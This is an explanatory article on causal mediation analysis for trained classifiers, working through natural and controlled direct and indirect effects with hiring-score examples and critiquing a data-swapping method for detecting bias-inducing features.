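# Estimating the natural direct and indirect impact of input features on a classifier by swapping data values

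## What are the direct and indirect effects of a feature on a prediction?

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of one variable on another into an indirect effect, which passes through a third variable, and a direct effect, which does not. Epidemiologists and social scientists developed it to answer questions such as how much of smoking's harm to the heart occurs through raised blood pressure. The same division applies to a trained classifier, a program that has learned from past cases to sort or score new ones. A classifier that scores job applicants may respond directly to an applicant's sex if sex is one of its inputs. It may also respond to years of work experience, which depend partly on sex, so sex can affect the score indirectly even if the classifier gives the sex column no weight.

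In *Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning*, Openja, Laberge and Khomh (2023) proposed estimating a feature's direct and indirect effects by swapping values in a table of test cases and measuring how far the predictions move. This takes little computation. Whether the swaps measure these effects depends on how the effects are defined, and statisticians took most of a decade to settle on precise definitions.

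### The classifier and the causal graph

Once trained, a classifier is a fixed function f. It takes a row of input columns, called features, and returns a prediction, such as a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly to recommend a loan. The same row always gives the same score. To find out how f behaves, analysts run it on a test set, a table of cases not used in training, with one row per person. In Openja and colleagues' setup, a row might represent a loan applicant, with columns for age, gender, race and credit history. They reduce every feature to two categories, so a feature x takes only the values 0 and 1.

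An analyst can't tell from f or the table alone why the columns vary together, so they draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Yu, Park and Moon (2026) drew one in *PopResume* for language models that screen résumés. Arrows run from a protected attribute such as gender to education, work experience, name and address, and from all of these to the score.

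Interventions define what the arrows mean. An intervention sets a variable to some value from outside and lets everything downstream respond, as a randomised trial does with a drug. This is different from selecting people who already have that value, because they may differ in other ways too. A counterfactual concerns one particular person. An example is the experience that this applicant, a woman, would have had by now if she had been a man.

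A mediator is a feature that another feature influences and that in turn influences the prediction. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) describes it as transmitting part of the effect. Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, gives the debt-to-income ratio as an example from lending, since generations of discriminatory housing and lending practices have affected it. A confounder influences both a feature and something downstream of that feature, so the two can be associated even if the first doesn't cause the second. For example, older applicants are more often married and also tend to earn more, so marriage will predict income in loan data even if marrying doesn't raise pay. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, complains that writers use "confounder" loosely. Some mean a common cause,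 such as age in this example, and others mean anything associated with both variables.

### Four effects

Y(x, m) is the prediction for a person after an intervention sets the feature to x and the mediator to m. M(x') is the value the mediator would take if the feature were set to x'. Y(x, M(x')) is therefore the prediction when the feature is set to x and the mediator has the value it would take under x'. Each effect below is an average over people, written E, for a change in the feature from a reference value of 0 to 1.

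The total effect lets the mediator respond to the change:

TE = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

A randomised trial of the feature, if one were possible, would measure the feature's total effect on the prediction. The raw gap between the average predictions for two groups usually differs from the total effect because confounders also contribute to the gap. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) calls the difference between the raw gap and the total effect the spurious effect.

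The controlled direct effect holds the mediator at one chosen value m for everybody, and there is a separate effect for each choice of m:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]

The natural direct effect changes the feature while each person keeps the mediator value that he or she would have had without the change:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

The natural indirect effect leaves the feature at 0 and moves each person's mediator to the value it would have had if the feature had changed:

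NIE = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

Controlled and natural direct effects are easy to confuse, but they can differ, as a hypothetical patient in Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) shows. The patient takes aspirin if and only if he is on a certain drug, and the drug works on him only in the presence of aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on him is zero, because the drug does nothing when his aspirin is held at the level he would take without it, which is none. The controlled direct effect is not zero if he is given aspirin regardless, because the drug then works. *Towards Group Fairness with Multiple Sensitive Attributes in Federated Foundation Models* (2025) gives a formula for the natural direct effect that holds the mediator at a single value m, which is actually the formula for the controlled direct effect.

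The controlled direct effect has no indirect counterpart. Holding the mediator constant blocks the indirect path, but the only way to block the direct path by holding a variable constant is to fix the feature itself, and then the mediator does not change in response to it. The definition of the natural indirect effect therefore fixes the feature and sets the mediator to the value it would have taken if the feature had changed.

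### Why anyone would want them apart

Pearl gives the example of a policymaker who wants to narrow a gender gap in hiring. One option is to curb employers' prejudice so that they decide without regard to gender. Another is to reform education so that men and women arrive with the same qualifications. How far the first option would narrow the gap depends on the direct effect of gender on hiring, while the second depends on the indirect effect, which runs through qualifications. Both options cost money, and the policymaker could not decide where to spend it from the total effect alone.

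The distinction also matters in law. Pearl quotes a 1996 US appeals court ruling that the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, sex or religion "and everything else had been the same." He reads this as an almost word-for-word description of the natural direct effect, in which "everything else" keeps the values it had before the imagined change. The indirect effect is relevant to lawmaking. Suppose a law forbids employers to ask about gender and nothing else in the application reveals it. Any gender gap that remains in hiring comes through qualifications, and someone drafting the law might want to know its size beforehand.

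Rajamanickam makes the same distinction between remedies for loans. If race affects the decision directly, the lender should fix the model. If it acts through debt-to-income ratios, the remedy lies upstream, such as in underwriting guidelines or community reinvestment. This is a little too simple, since indirect effects can also be unfair. Yu and colleagues divide the indirect effect of a protected attribute on a résumé score into two parts. The part through education and experience may be lawful under the US doctrine of business necessity, but they class the part through name and address with redlining, the use of a proxy to disadvantage a protected group.

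### From Robins and Greenland to Pearl

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, introduced the natural direct effect to epidemiology under an earlier name, the "pure" direct effect. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, explain it as the effect a treatment would have had on the outcome if something had blocked its effect on the intermediate variable. Their example is a trial of smoking cessation, with high blood pressure as the intermediate variable and heart attack as the outcome.

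After defining the quantity, Robins and Greenland showed that the usual way to estimate a direct effect, adjusting for the intermediate variable, can give a biased answer. They also showed that randomising the exposure does not separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where every subject goes through both conditions in turn. Also randomising a treatment that blocks the intermediate does separate them, but only if the exposure and the intermediate never interact to cause disease.

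Y(1, M(0)) is difficult to estimate because it is a nested counterfactual, in which the feature is 1 but the mediator takes the value it would have had if the feature were 0. To learn M(0) for some person, an experimenter has to set the feature to 0, and so cannot also observe the same person at the same moment with the feature at 1. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) calls such a quantity "cross-world" for this reason, and points out that it matches no experiment on the feature and the mediator. Setting the mediator to a convenient constant does not solve the problem, because it changes the quantity being measured. In the aspirin example, it would measure the effect in a world where everybody takes the same dose, when the question was about people who keep their own habits.

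According to Pearl, the 1992 result led researchers to neglect natural effects for nine years because they thought these effects had no empirical content. Pearl had shared the doubt, at least about indirect effects, and his 2000 book treated them as lacking operational meaning. The 2001 paper reversed that view. It defined direct and indirect effects in one notation that works for any model, including nonlinear ones, and stated conditions under which both can be estimated from data. It also explained that natural effects inform decisions about disabling a pathway while leaving the variables on it free to vary for other reasons. For example, a drug company needs the natural direct effect to know whether its drug will still work once it no longer causes headaches and patients no longer take extra aspirin for them.

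Robins and Richardson dispute one of Pearl's conditions, which requires independence between quantities from different worlds. They construct a case in which this independence fails and the estimate is wrong, but no experiment on the variables in the graph could reveal the error. Much of this difficulty does not arise with a trained classifier.

### A worked example

Take a hiring score with two input columns. Let x be 0 for women and 1 for men, and let m be 1 for applicants with at least five years' experience and 0 for the rest. The classifier computes

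f(x, m) = 0.2 + 0.1x + 0.4m

and experience depends on sex: m is 1 for 30% of people if x = 0 and for 50% if x = 1. Assume no confounders.

With x at 0 and experience at the women's rate, the average score is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.32. With x at 1 and experience at the men's rate, it is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50, so the total effect is 0.18. Changing x to 1 but leaving experience at the women's rate gives 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the direct effect (NDE) is 0.42 − 0.32 = 0.10. Leaving x at 0 but raising experience to the men's rate gives 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40, so the indirect effect (NIE) is 0.40 − 0.32 = 0.08. Here the two effects add up to the total.

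We can read these effects from the coefficients. The direct effect is 0.1, the coefficient of x, and the controlled direct effect is also 0.1 for any value of m. The indirect effect is 0.4, the coefficient of m, times the 20-point change in experience. Social scientists did mediation analysis this way for decades, using linear equations, where the method works.

### When the feature and the mediator interact

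Now let experience count for more in a man's application than in a woman's:

f(x, m) = 0.2 + 0.1x + 0.2m + 0.2xm

Experience adds 0.2 to a woman's score and 0.4 to a man's. The shares with experience are as before.

| Average score or effect | Without interaction | With interaction |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0, mediator M(0) | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| x = 1, mediator M(0) | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| x = 0, mediator M(1) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
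| x = 1, mediator M(1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total effect | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| NDE | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| NIE (feature held at 0) | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Indirect effect with the feature held at 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The NDE and the NIE now sum to 0.20, while the total effect is 0.24. The remaining 0.04 is the interaction coefficient, 0.2, times the 0.2 rise in the share with experience. It arises only when sex and experience change together, and neither natural effect involves changing both. The aspirin patient is the extreme case. If aspirin alone does nothing for him, the drug cures him even though his natural direct and indirect effects are both zero.

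The correct identity takes one line of algebra. Start from the total effect, E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))], then subtract and add the middle term E[Y(1, M(0))]:

TE = {E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]} + {E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]}

The right-hand bracket is the NDE, and the left-hand bracket is an indirect effect with the feature held at 1 instead of 0. In the example, the indirect effect is 0.08 and the NDE is 0.16, which add up to 0.24. Pearl writes this sum as a subtraction, in which the total effect equals the NDE minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from 1 back to 0, which here is −0.08. The total effect can also be split using the other middle term, E[Y(0, M(1))]. The indirect effect is then the NIE of 0.04, and the direct effect is 0.20, calculated with experience at the men's rate. Robins and colleagues give both versions and label the parts "pure" and "total". Each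 version pairs a pure effect with a total one, because two pure effects don't add up to the feature's total effect unless there is no interaction.

Yu and colleagues and Rajamanickam both define the NIE with the feature at 1, so that the NDE and NIE always add up to the total effect. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* keeps the feature at its reference value, as Pearl does. Pearl objects that the additive definition is redundant, since it is just the total minus the NDE, and that it no longer describes the same change from 0 to 1 as the other effects. That seems a fair objection to the name, but the quantity is still useful, as his own numerical example shows. A training programme raises students' pass rate by 0.46, partly by getting them to do more homework. The NDE is 0.32, so 0.14 of the gain, about 30%, would vanish if homework did not respond to the programme.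 Pearl calls this the share *owed to* homework. The extra homework without the programme would raise the pass rate by only 0.035, less than 8% of the gain, which he calls the share *explained by* homework. The smaller share is the one to use when deciding whether homework alone could replace the programme, while the larger shows how much of the gain depends on the extra homework.

The total effect can be divided further to show the interaction separately. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) credits the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele with a four-way decomposition of the total effect that unites mediation and interaction. For the second hiring score, the four parts are 0.10 for sex among people without experience, 0.06 for its interaction with the experience people have anyway, 0.04 for its interaction with the additional experience, and 0.04 for the additional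 experience by itself. The first two parts make up the NDE, and the last is the NIE. The third part counts toward the direct or the indirect effect depending on the convention.

This matters for classifiers because decision trees and neural networks routinely produce interactions. Openja and colleagues define their natural indirect impact with the feature held at its reference value, and state that the natural direct and indirect impacts add up to the total effect. This holds for the first hiring score but not for the second.

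### What is special about a trained model

In the smoking trial, nobody knows the function that determines heart attacks from smoking and blood pressure. Researchers have to estimate it from patient data, and unmeasured causes of both high blood pressure and heart attacks can bias the estimate. For a classifier, that function is f, and anyone with access to it can enter a row, change one cell and enter it again. Four queries, one for each combination of x and m, are enough to determine either hiring score completely.

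*Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) uses the black-box function as the equation for the outcome and needs a causal model only for the inputs. *CAFÉ* (2025), which tests whether a model has "unlearned" data it was supposed to forget, also uses query access to the model and a causal graph. It changes one feature while holding the rest of the row fixed to measure the direct influence, then lets the change spread to the downstream features to measure the mediated influence.

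Knowing f also removes most of the cross-world difficulty. For a classifier with these two inputs, Y(1, M(0)) is simply f(1, M(0)). Its average depends on f and on the distribution the mediator would have if the feature were 0, which involves only one world. (If f has further inputs, one needs to know how the mediator and those inputs would vary together in that world.) A hidden cause can affect the prediction only through the columns, because the prediction has no other causes.

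However, all these effects are on the prediction, and they may differ from effects on the outcome being predicted. Loftus and colleagues simulated a world in which parental income raises school funding, funding raises graduates' salaries, and income has a negative direct effect on salary. They trained a random forest, a predictor made of many decision trees, on the simulated data. The direct effect of income on its predictions was positive, so an analyst who mistook it for the direct effect on salary would have had the sign wrong.

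We still don't know how the other inputs respond to the feature. Suppose a woman in the test set has two years' experience. Her row already contains M(0), so changing her sex column to 1 and querying f again gives her natural direct effect exactly. Her natural indirect effect also requires M(1), the experience she would have had as a man, which querying f cannot produce. A man's row has the same problem when the reference is 0, because his M(0) is missing. The missing value has to come from outside the classifier, and Openja and colleagues supply it by swapping in a value from the mediator's opposite category.

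## How does swapping test-set values produce the estimates?

Openja and colleagues aim to rank all of a classifier's features by how strongly they influence its predictions, without anyone naming the sensitive ones in advance. Most bias tests compare groups defined by a protected attribute, such as sex or race, so they miss other features that nobody thought to test. Domain experts can then use the ranking to decide which influences are acceptable. A car insurer, for instance, may want its model to consider gender because men and women have accidents at different rates.

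Alelyani (2021), in *Detection and Evaluation of Machine Learning Bias*, had already altered one feature at a time and measured the change in the predictions. Girhepuje (2023), in *Identifying and Examining Machine Learning Biases on Adult Dataset*, took a similar approach to US census records, applying what he calls "alternation functions" to potentially biased attributes. Openja and colleagues credit Alelyani when they define a potentially bias-inducing feature as one whose swapping makes the predictions diverge widely. However, they argue that altering only that feature gives a misleading answer if other features depend on it, so they add a double swap, which changes a mediator along with the feature.

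### Preparing the data

Before swapping values, Openja and colleagues remove features that correlate highly with each other, because a model such as logistic regression spreads its weight across correlated columns, which distorts the ranking. They then train the classifier on 90% of the rows and test it on the other 10%, repeating this for ten different splits. They swap values only in the test rows and leave the trained classifier unchanged.

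Removing correlated features can also remove mediators, because a mediator that depends strongly on another feature correlates highly with it. If sex almost completely determined who had work experience, an analyst following these steps might delete the experience column, and with it the strongest indirect route from sex to the score.

The next step is to split each feature into two categories. Some features, such as sex in these data sets, already have two. For the others, the cut is at the midpoint of the range:

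cut = (smallest value + largest value) / 2

For ages from 17 to 70, the formula gives a split point of 43.5. Openja and colleagues split the same ages at 30 in their example, which does not follow from their formula. The categories only determine which values count as opposite. An age of 20 stays 20 in the table unless a swap changes it.

Splitting a feature at the midpoint of its range can leave most people on one side. One of the four data sets describes Portuguese secondary-school students and includes a count of absences that runs from 0 to 93, so the midpoint is 46.5. Few students are likely to have more absences than that. A student with two absences would have at least 47 after a swap. Splitting at the median would have put about half the students on each side, and the typical swap would have changed the count much less.

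### Choosing rows and replacing values

The program randomly picks which test rows to change. The share of rows it changes, called the swap ratio, is 50% by default, and the experiments also used 10%, 30% and 70%. In each chosen row, the program replaces the feature's value with a random one from the opposite category, so "female" becomes "male" and an age of 20 becomes some age above the cutoff.

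The term "data swapping" comes from statistical disclosure control, which statistical offices use to publish records without exposing the people in them. Openja and colleagues cite a textbook by Willenborg and De Waal, who define a swap as an exchange of values between two records. If a man's record and a woman's record exchange their entries for sex, the numbers of men and women in the table stay the same. Openja and colleagues instead replace values, so the totals can change. Suppose a test set has 80 men and 20 women. Changing the sex entry in a random half of the records switches about 40 from male to female and about 10 from female to male, which leaves about 50 of each.

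At a swap ratio of 50%, each entry in a two-valued column has an even chance of flipping, whatever the original split. The new column is effectively a series of coin tosses, unrelated to the old values or to the rest of the row. This makes the single swap similar to permutation feature importance, an older technique that shuffles a column to break its connection with the others. If a two-valued feature divides the rows evenly, a single swap at the default ratio produces much the same table as a shuffle, although Openja and colleagues say that their way of altering the input is the main difference from such techniques. The methods differ more clearly in what they measure. Permutation importance measures how much worse the model performs, while swapping measures how far the predictions move, whether or not they were right before the swap.

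The swap ratio also affects the size of the result. Swapping values in more rows changes more predictions, and in the experiments the distances grew with the ratio, so an impact measured at 10% is not comparable with one measured at 50%.

### The limit on distortion

Some replacements would produce implausible rows. Openja and colleagues give the example of a capital gain of 2,000 changing to 0, and they set a maximum distortion to prevent this. If the new value is too far from the old one, the row keeps its original value. Two-valued features are exempt because flipping one always counts as a distance of 1, which would exceed any smaller limit.

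The experiments used a limit of 0.2, or 20%, but it is unclear what this is 20% of. The formula for numeric features is just the difference between the old and new values. Taken literally, this formula would make the limit rule out every swap of a feature measured in whole numbers, because the smallest possible change is 1.

Suppose instead that the limit is 20% of the feature's range, which is 10.6 years for ages from 17 to 70. Only people aged 34 to 53 could then cross the cut at 43.5, and many of their swaps would fail too. A 40-year-old could become 44 to 50, but not 51 to 70, so about three in four attempts would fail if the program draws each age from 44 to 70 with equal probability. The 20-year-old in Openja and colleagues' example could not change age at all.

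Rejected swaps can affect how features rank. A rejected swap leaves the prediction unchanged, so a numeric feature with many rejections will seem to have little influence. A two-valued feature changes in every chosen row, so it may rank differently from a numeric feature even if the classifier depends on both equally. The problem doesn't arise if the analyst converts numeric features to two categories before training, as Openja and colleagues did with their heart-disease data.

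The limit of 0.2 comes from the 80% rule, a US guideline on discrimination in hiring. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The rule compares outcomes between groups and has no bearing on how much an analyst can change a person's age before the row becomes unrealistic, so the limit is essentially arbitrary. A better-founded limit would depend on which combinations of values real people have.

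### The single swap

To measure a feature's impact with a single swap, the program runs the classifier on the original test set and on the swapped one, then calculates the distance between the two sets of predictions. Let X be the test set, X_x the same table after swapping feature x in the chosen rows, and D the distance:

single-swap impact = D(f(X), f(X_x))

Openja and colleagues calculate D in four ways, using the Hellinger, total variation and Wasserstein distances and the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

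The lawsuit over Harvard admissions includes a well-known example of this kind of comparison. The plaintiff's expert, economist Peter Arcidiacono, considered a male Asian-American applicant who was not disadvantaged and whose other characteristics gave him a 25% chance of admission. Changing only his race would raise this to 36% if he were white, 77% if Hispanic and 95% if African-American. Openja and colleagues cite these figures as part of their motivation, but they object that such a comparison keeps every other characteristic the same, including any that race may have influenced.

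They call the result of a single swap the "controlled direct impact", but the name doesn't quite fit. Each person keeps their own mediator value, not one chosen for everybody, so the result is that person's natural direct effect, with their actual category as the reference. Swapping sex only in the women's rows and averaging the changes in their scores would give the natural direct effect among women of changing x from 0 to 1. The swapping procedure picks rows without regard to sex, so it mixes this effect with the effect of changes in the other direction.

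### The double swaps

Openja and colleagues use double swaps, each involving a feature x and one mediator m, to estimate what they call the natural impacts. An ordering of the features, partly supplied by the user and partly calculated from the data, determines which features can be mediators for which others.

For the direct impact, the program swaps the mediator in the chosen rows, giving a table X_m. It then swaps the feature in the same rows, giving X_mx, and compares the predictions for these two tables:

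direct impact = D(f(X_m), f(X_mx))

Both tables contain the swapped mediator values, so any difference in the predictions comes from the feature.

For the indirect impact, the program starts again from the original test set and reverses the order. It swaps the feature to get X_x, then the mediator to get X_xm, and again compares the two:

indirect impact = D(f(X_x), f(X_xm))

The feature now has its swapped value in both tables, and only the mediator differs.

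Neither comparison uses the original predictions, because Openja and colleagues take the category that the person does not belong to as the reference. For a woman, the direct comparison changes sex while holding her experience at the level she would have had as a man. The indirect comparison treats her as a man throughout and changes her experience from the level she has as a woman to the level she would have had as a man. That level is unknown, so both comparisons use the swapped value of m in its place.

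The double swap is unnecessary for estimating the direct impact, because a single swap is enough if the woman's own category is the reference. The double swap also requires a guess about her experience, even though the direct impact doesn't depend on that guess.

The distortion limit can also prevent a mediator swap. If the new mediator value is too far from the old one, the row keeps its original m. For that row, the direct comparison then swaps only the feature, and the indirect comparison shows no change.

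### Four applicants

The hiring score f(x, m) = 0.2 + 0.1x + 0.4m illustrates all these swaps. As before, x is 0 for women and 1 for men, and m is 1 for applicants with at least five years' experience. In this example, the test set has four applicants, A to D, and a swap ratio of 50% selects A and D.

| Applicant | x | m | Original score | Sex swapped | Experience swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
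| A (chosen) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D (chosen) | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The single-swap estimate comes from comparing the original scores with those in the "sex swapped" column. A's score rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and D's falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

The direct impact is estimated by comparing the scores under "experience swapped" and "both swapped". A's score rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and D's falls from 0.3 to 0.2. These changes are the same size as in the single swap, because sex changes this score by 0.1 whatever a person's experience.

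The estimate of the indirect impact comes from comparing the "sex swapped" and "both swapped" scores. A's score goes from 0.3 to 0.7 and D's from 0.6 to 0.2, a change of 0.4 in each.

To get one number from each comparison, we can average the size of the changes over all four applicants, counting B and C as zero. This gives 0.05 for the single swap, 0.05 for the direct impact and 0.20 for the indirect impact. Dividing these by the swap ratio gives the average change per chosen row, or 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 respectively. The four distance measures in the swapping study can give quite different numbers because they compare the overall distributions of scores instead of matching scores row by row.

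The 0.1 matches the natural direct effect calculated earlier for this score. The 0.4 is five times the natural indirect effect of 0.08 because the double swap reversed the experience of both chosen applicants, whereas changing x from 0 to 1 raises the share of people with experience by only 20 percentage points.

With the interacting score, f(x, m) = 0.2 + 0.1x + 0.2m + 0.2xm, the single swap and the direct double swap no longer agree for each person. A's natural direct effect is 0.1, the rise in her score when her sex is changed but she keeps her actual lack of experience. The double swap first gives her five years' experience, and changing her sex then raises her score by 0.3. For D, the change is 0.3 in the single swap and 0.1 in the double swap, so the averages still match in this small table. They would not match if the program had chosen only A.

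### Adding up over the mediators

Most features have more than one possible mediator. Openja and colleagues perform the double swaps separately for each feature-mediator pair and add the pair's direct and indirect impacts. They then add the results for all the feature's mediators and call the sum its "total natural impact".

In the paper's data on criminal defendants in Florida, for example, four features come after race in the ordering. With total variation distance and a 50% swap ratio, the pairwise results for race are 0.07 with sex, 0.23 with age, 0.17 with the number of prior offences and 0.11 with the degree of the charge. The total natural impact of race is the sum of these, 0.58.

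This sum overcounts a feature's direct impact because every pair includes it. With four mediators, the total includes the direct impact of race four times. We could also add a column to the hiring data that the score ignores, such as the applicant's favourite colour in two categories. If the ordering treats it as a mediator of sex, the new pair has an indirect impact of 0 but a direct impact of 0.05. The total for sex rises from 0.25 to 0.30, although the classifier's scores do not change.

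This holds for any score that simply adds up its inputs. Let b be the coefficient of a two-valued feature, c₁ to c_K the coefficients of its K two-valued mediators, and r the swap ratio. If we again average the size of the changes across rows, then

total natural impact = r × (K|b| + |c₁| + … + |c_K|)

The total effect from mediation analysis includes b only once and multiplies each mediator's coefficient by the amount the mediator actually changes. A feature with many mediators can therefore rank above one with few, even if the classifier gives it less weight. The last feature in the ordering has no mediators, so it has no pairs to add up, however strong its direct influence.

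Swapping features in pairs also leaves the other mediators unchanged. Suppose sex influences education and education influences work experience. When the program swaps sex and education, experience stays the same, so the comparison misses any influence education has on the score through experience. Swapping sex and experience doesn't reliably capture this influence, because it reverses a person's experience whether or not education would have changed it.

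The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of features, but each pair needs only a few new sets of predictions. The student data have 23 features in the ordering, so there are at most 253 pairs and 506 comparisons for each distance measure and swap ratio. This still takes little compute for a small model such as the logistic regression in these experiments, because the program never has to retrain it.

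### Repeating the calculation

Anyone repeating the work will find some conflicts in the written description. Openja and colleagues define the double swaps by comparing the two swapped tables with each other, as above. But their list of experimental steps also compares the original predictions with the double-swapped ones, which would measure the effect of changing the feature and the mediator together. For applicant A and the first hiring score, the total is the same either way. The direct and indirect changes of 0.1 and 0.4 add up to 0.5, and changing both inputs together also raises her score by 0.5. With the interacting score, the direct and indirect changes of 0.3 and 0.4 add up to 0.7, but changing both inputs together still raises her score by 0.5.

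Algorithm 1, which outlines the swapping program in the 2023 preprint, contains a mistake. It copies each row of the test set into a new table and checks whether the row is among those chosen and within the distortion limit. If so, it should replace the feature's value, but the printed line copies the original row again. A program that followed these instructions would return the test set unchanged, and every feature would have an impact of zero. The reported distances are not zero, and the surrounding text describes the replacement clearly, so this is probably a misprint and not an error in the experiments. Openja and colleagues, who published the journal version in *Empirical Software Engineering* in 2024, state that their code and intermediate results are in a public repository. A new implementation should be checked against that code before anyone relies on its rankings.

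## Does a swapped mediator take the value it would really have had?

Usually it does not. The natural indirect effect depends on the value each person's mediator would take if the feature changed. The double swap gives every chosen row a value from the mediator's opposite category, whether or not changing the feature would have done so. With a two-valued mediator, the swapped and real values match for everyone only if changing the feature would flip each person's mediator.

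Openja and colleagues define the effect correctly, then make this substitution without justifying it. The substitution would be exact if every man and no woman had five years' experience, and sex alone caused that difference. But in that case, removing correlated features would already have deleted either the sex column or the experience column.

### Flipping and responding

In the first hiring score, f(x, m) = 0.2 + 0.1x + 0.4m, experience adds 0.4 to anyone's score, and 30% of women and 50% of men have it. Suppose the program has chosen a large group of women and has already changed their sex to male. The swap now reverses their experience, so the 30% who had it lose it and the other 70% gain it. The share with experience rises from 30% to 70%, but it would have risen only to 50% if they had really been men. The swap therefore raises the average score by 0.16, twice the true effect of 0.08.

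For men the error goes the other way. Half of them have experience, and flipping every man's value still leaves half with it, so their average score doesn't change. But it would fall by 0.08 if their experience dropped to the women's rate.

| Chosen rows | Share with experience | Share if sex had really changed | Share after the swap | True indirect effect | Average change from the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
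| Women, scored as men | 30% | 50% | 70% | +0.08 | +0.16 |
| Men, scored as women | 50% | 30% | 50% | −0.08 | 0 |

Each man's score changes by 0.4, but half the scores go up and half go down, so the changes cancel out in any comparison of averages or overall distributions.

The men's rate of experience does not affect the result for women. If a share p₀ of women have experience, the swap changes it to 1 − p₀, a shift of 1 − 2p₀. The true shift is p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is the share of men with experience. Suppose sex had no influence on experience, so that 30% of men had it too. The true indirect effect would be zero, but the swap would still raise the women's average score by 0.16. If 70% of women and 90% of men had experience, the swap would lower the women's share to 30% when it should rise to 90%.

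The two shifts are equal only if p₁ = 1 − p₀, for example if the shares are 30% and 70%. Even then, the swap may produce the right share for the group while giving some women the wrong value of m. With the original shares of 30% and 50%, the swap changes m for everyone, but only between 20% and 80% of women would have had a different value as men. The upper limit would apply if all of the 30% with experience lost it and another 50% gained it.

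If a mediator has more than two values, the program draws the new one at random from the opposite category. This is the wrong distribution, because it depends on which part of the mediator's range the person is already in and not on the feature. A random draw from the right distribution would be acceptable. Rajamanickam defines "interventional" effects, which replace each person's own hypothetical mediator value with a random draw from the distribution for a given value of the feature, among people with the same background characteristics. Drawing the women's experience from the men's distribution would give half of the women experience, and the average indirect effect would be the correct 0.08.

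### What the double swap compares

Here x′ and m′ are the opposite categories of a person's feature and mediator. The indirect comparison contrasts f(x′, m) with f(x′, m′), two joint interventions that each set both columns from outside. In mediation analysis, this is the controlled direct effect of the mediator on the prediction, with the feature held at its opposite value. It measures how the classifier uses experience, but not how sex affects experience.

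If flipping a two-valued mediator changes nobody's prediction, the classifier doesn't use it in those rows, and no indirect effect can pass through it. If the predictions do change, the average size of the change is an upper limit on the indirect effect through that mediator, because a real response can at most flip it. In the first hiring score the limit is 0.4, far above 0.08, but if it had been 0.01, an auditor could reasonably have stopped there. The limit holds only if the auditor compares each row's prediction before and after the flip. Comparing overall distributions would give zero for the men, which is below the true effect.

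The swaps can also reveal interactions between the feature and the mediator without extra predictions. Each row already has four predictions: the original, one with the feature swapped, one with the mediator swapped, and one with both swapped. The interaction is the first plus the last, minus the other two. For Applicant A, a woman without experience, it is 0.2 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.6 = 0 under the first hiring score. Under the second, f(x, m) = 0.2 + 0.1x + 0.2m + 0.2xm, it is 0.2 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is the coefficient of xm.

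To get from these contrasts to an indirect effect, an analyst also needs an estimate of how the mediator responds to the feature.

### When the direct impact survives

The direct comparison changes the feature while the mediator stays at its swapped value. If the score adds a part that depends on x to a part that depends on m, the second part is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so a wrong mediator value does not affect the result. This is why the double swap gave the correct direct effect under the first hiring score.

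With an interaction, the mediator's value matters. Under the second score, being male is worth 0.1 to an applicant without experience and 0.3 to one with it. The effect for the chosen women therefore depends on how many of them have experience when their sex changes:

| Experience of the chosen women | Share with experience | Average direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Their own, as in the standard definition | 30% | 0.16 |
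| What they would have had as men, as in the swapping study's definition | 50% | 0.20 |
| The opposite of their own, as in the double swap | 70% | 0.24 |

The double swap overstates the effect by 50% compared with the standard definition, and by 20% compared with Openja and colleagues' own definition. A single swap would have given the correct value of 0.16.

A model can also be additive on one scale and not on another. Suppose an employer uses the first hiring score but interviews only applicants who score above 0.65. Only men with experience, who score 0.7, pass. Changing a woman's sex then changes the decision only if she has experience. With the women's own experience, the direct effect on the chance of an interview is therefore 30 percentage points. The double swap gives 70 points, although the underlying score has no interaction.

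Logistic regression behaves similarly. It adds up its inputs on the log-odds scale and then converts the sum to a probability. Suppose the log-odds are −2 + x + 2m. Changing x from 0 to 1 always adds 1 to the log-odds, but it raises the probability from 12% to 27% for someone without experience (m = 0) and from 50% to 73% for someone with it (m = 1). An analyst who measures effects on probabilities therefore can't assume that the mediator's level doesn't matter.

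### Rows that describe nobody

A wrong mediator value can also produce a row that no real person would have. In the Portuguese student data, absences come last in the ordering of features, so the program treats them as a possible mediator for all 22 other features. When it swaps sex and absences without a limit on distortion, a girl with two absences becomes a boy with at least 47, which is surely a larger change than sex would cause.

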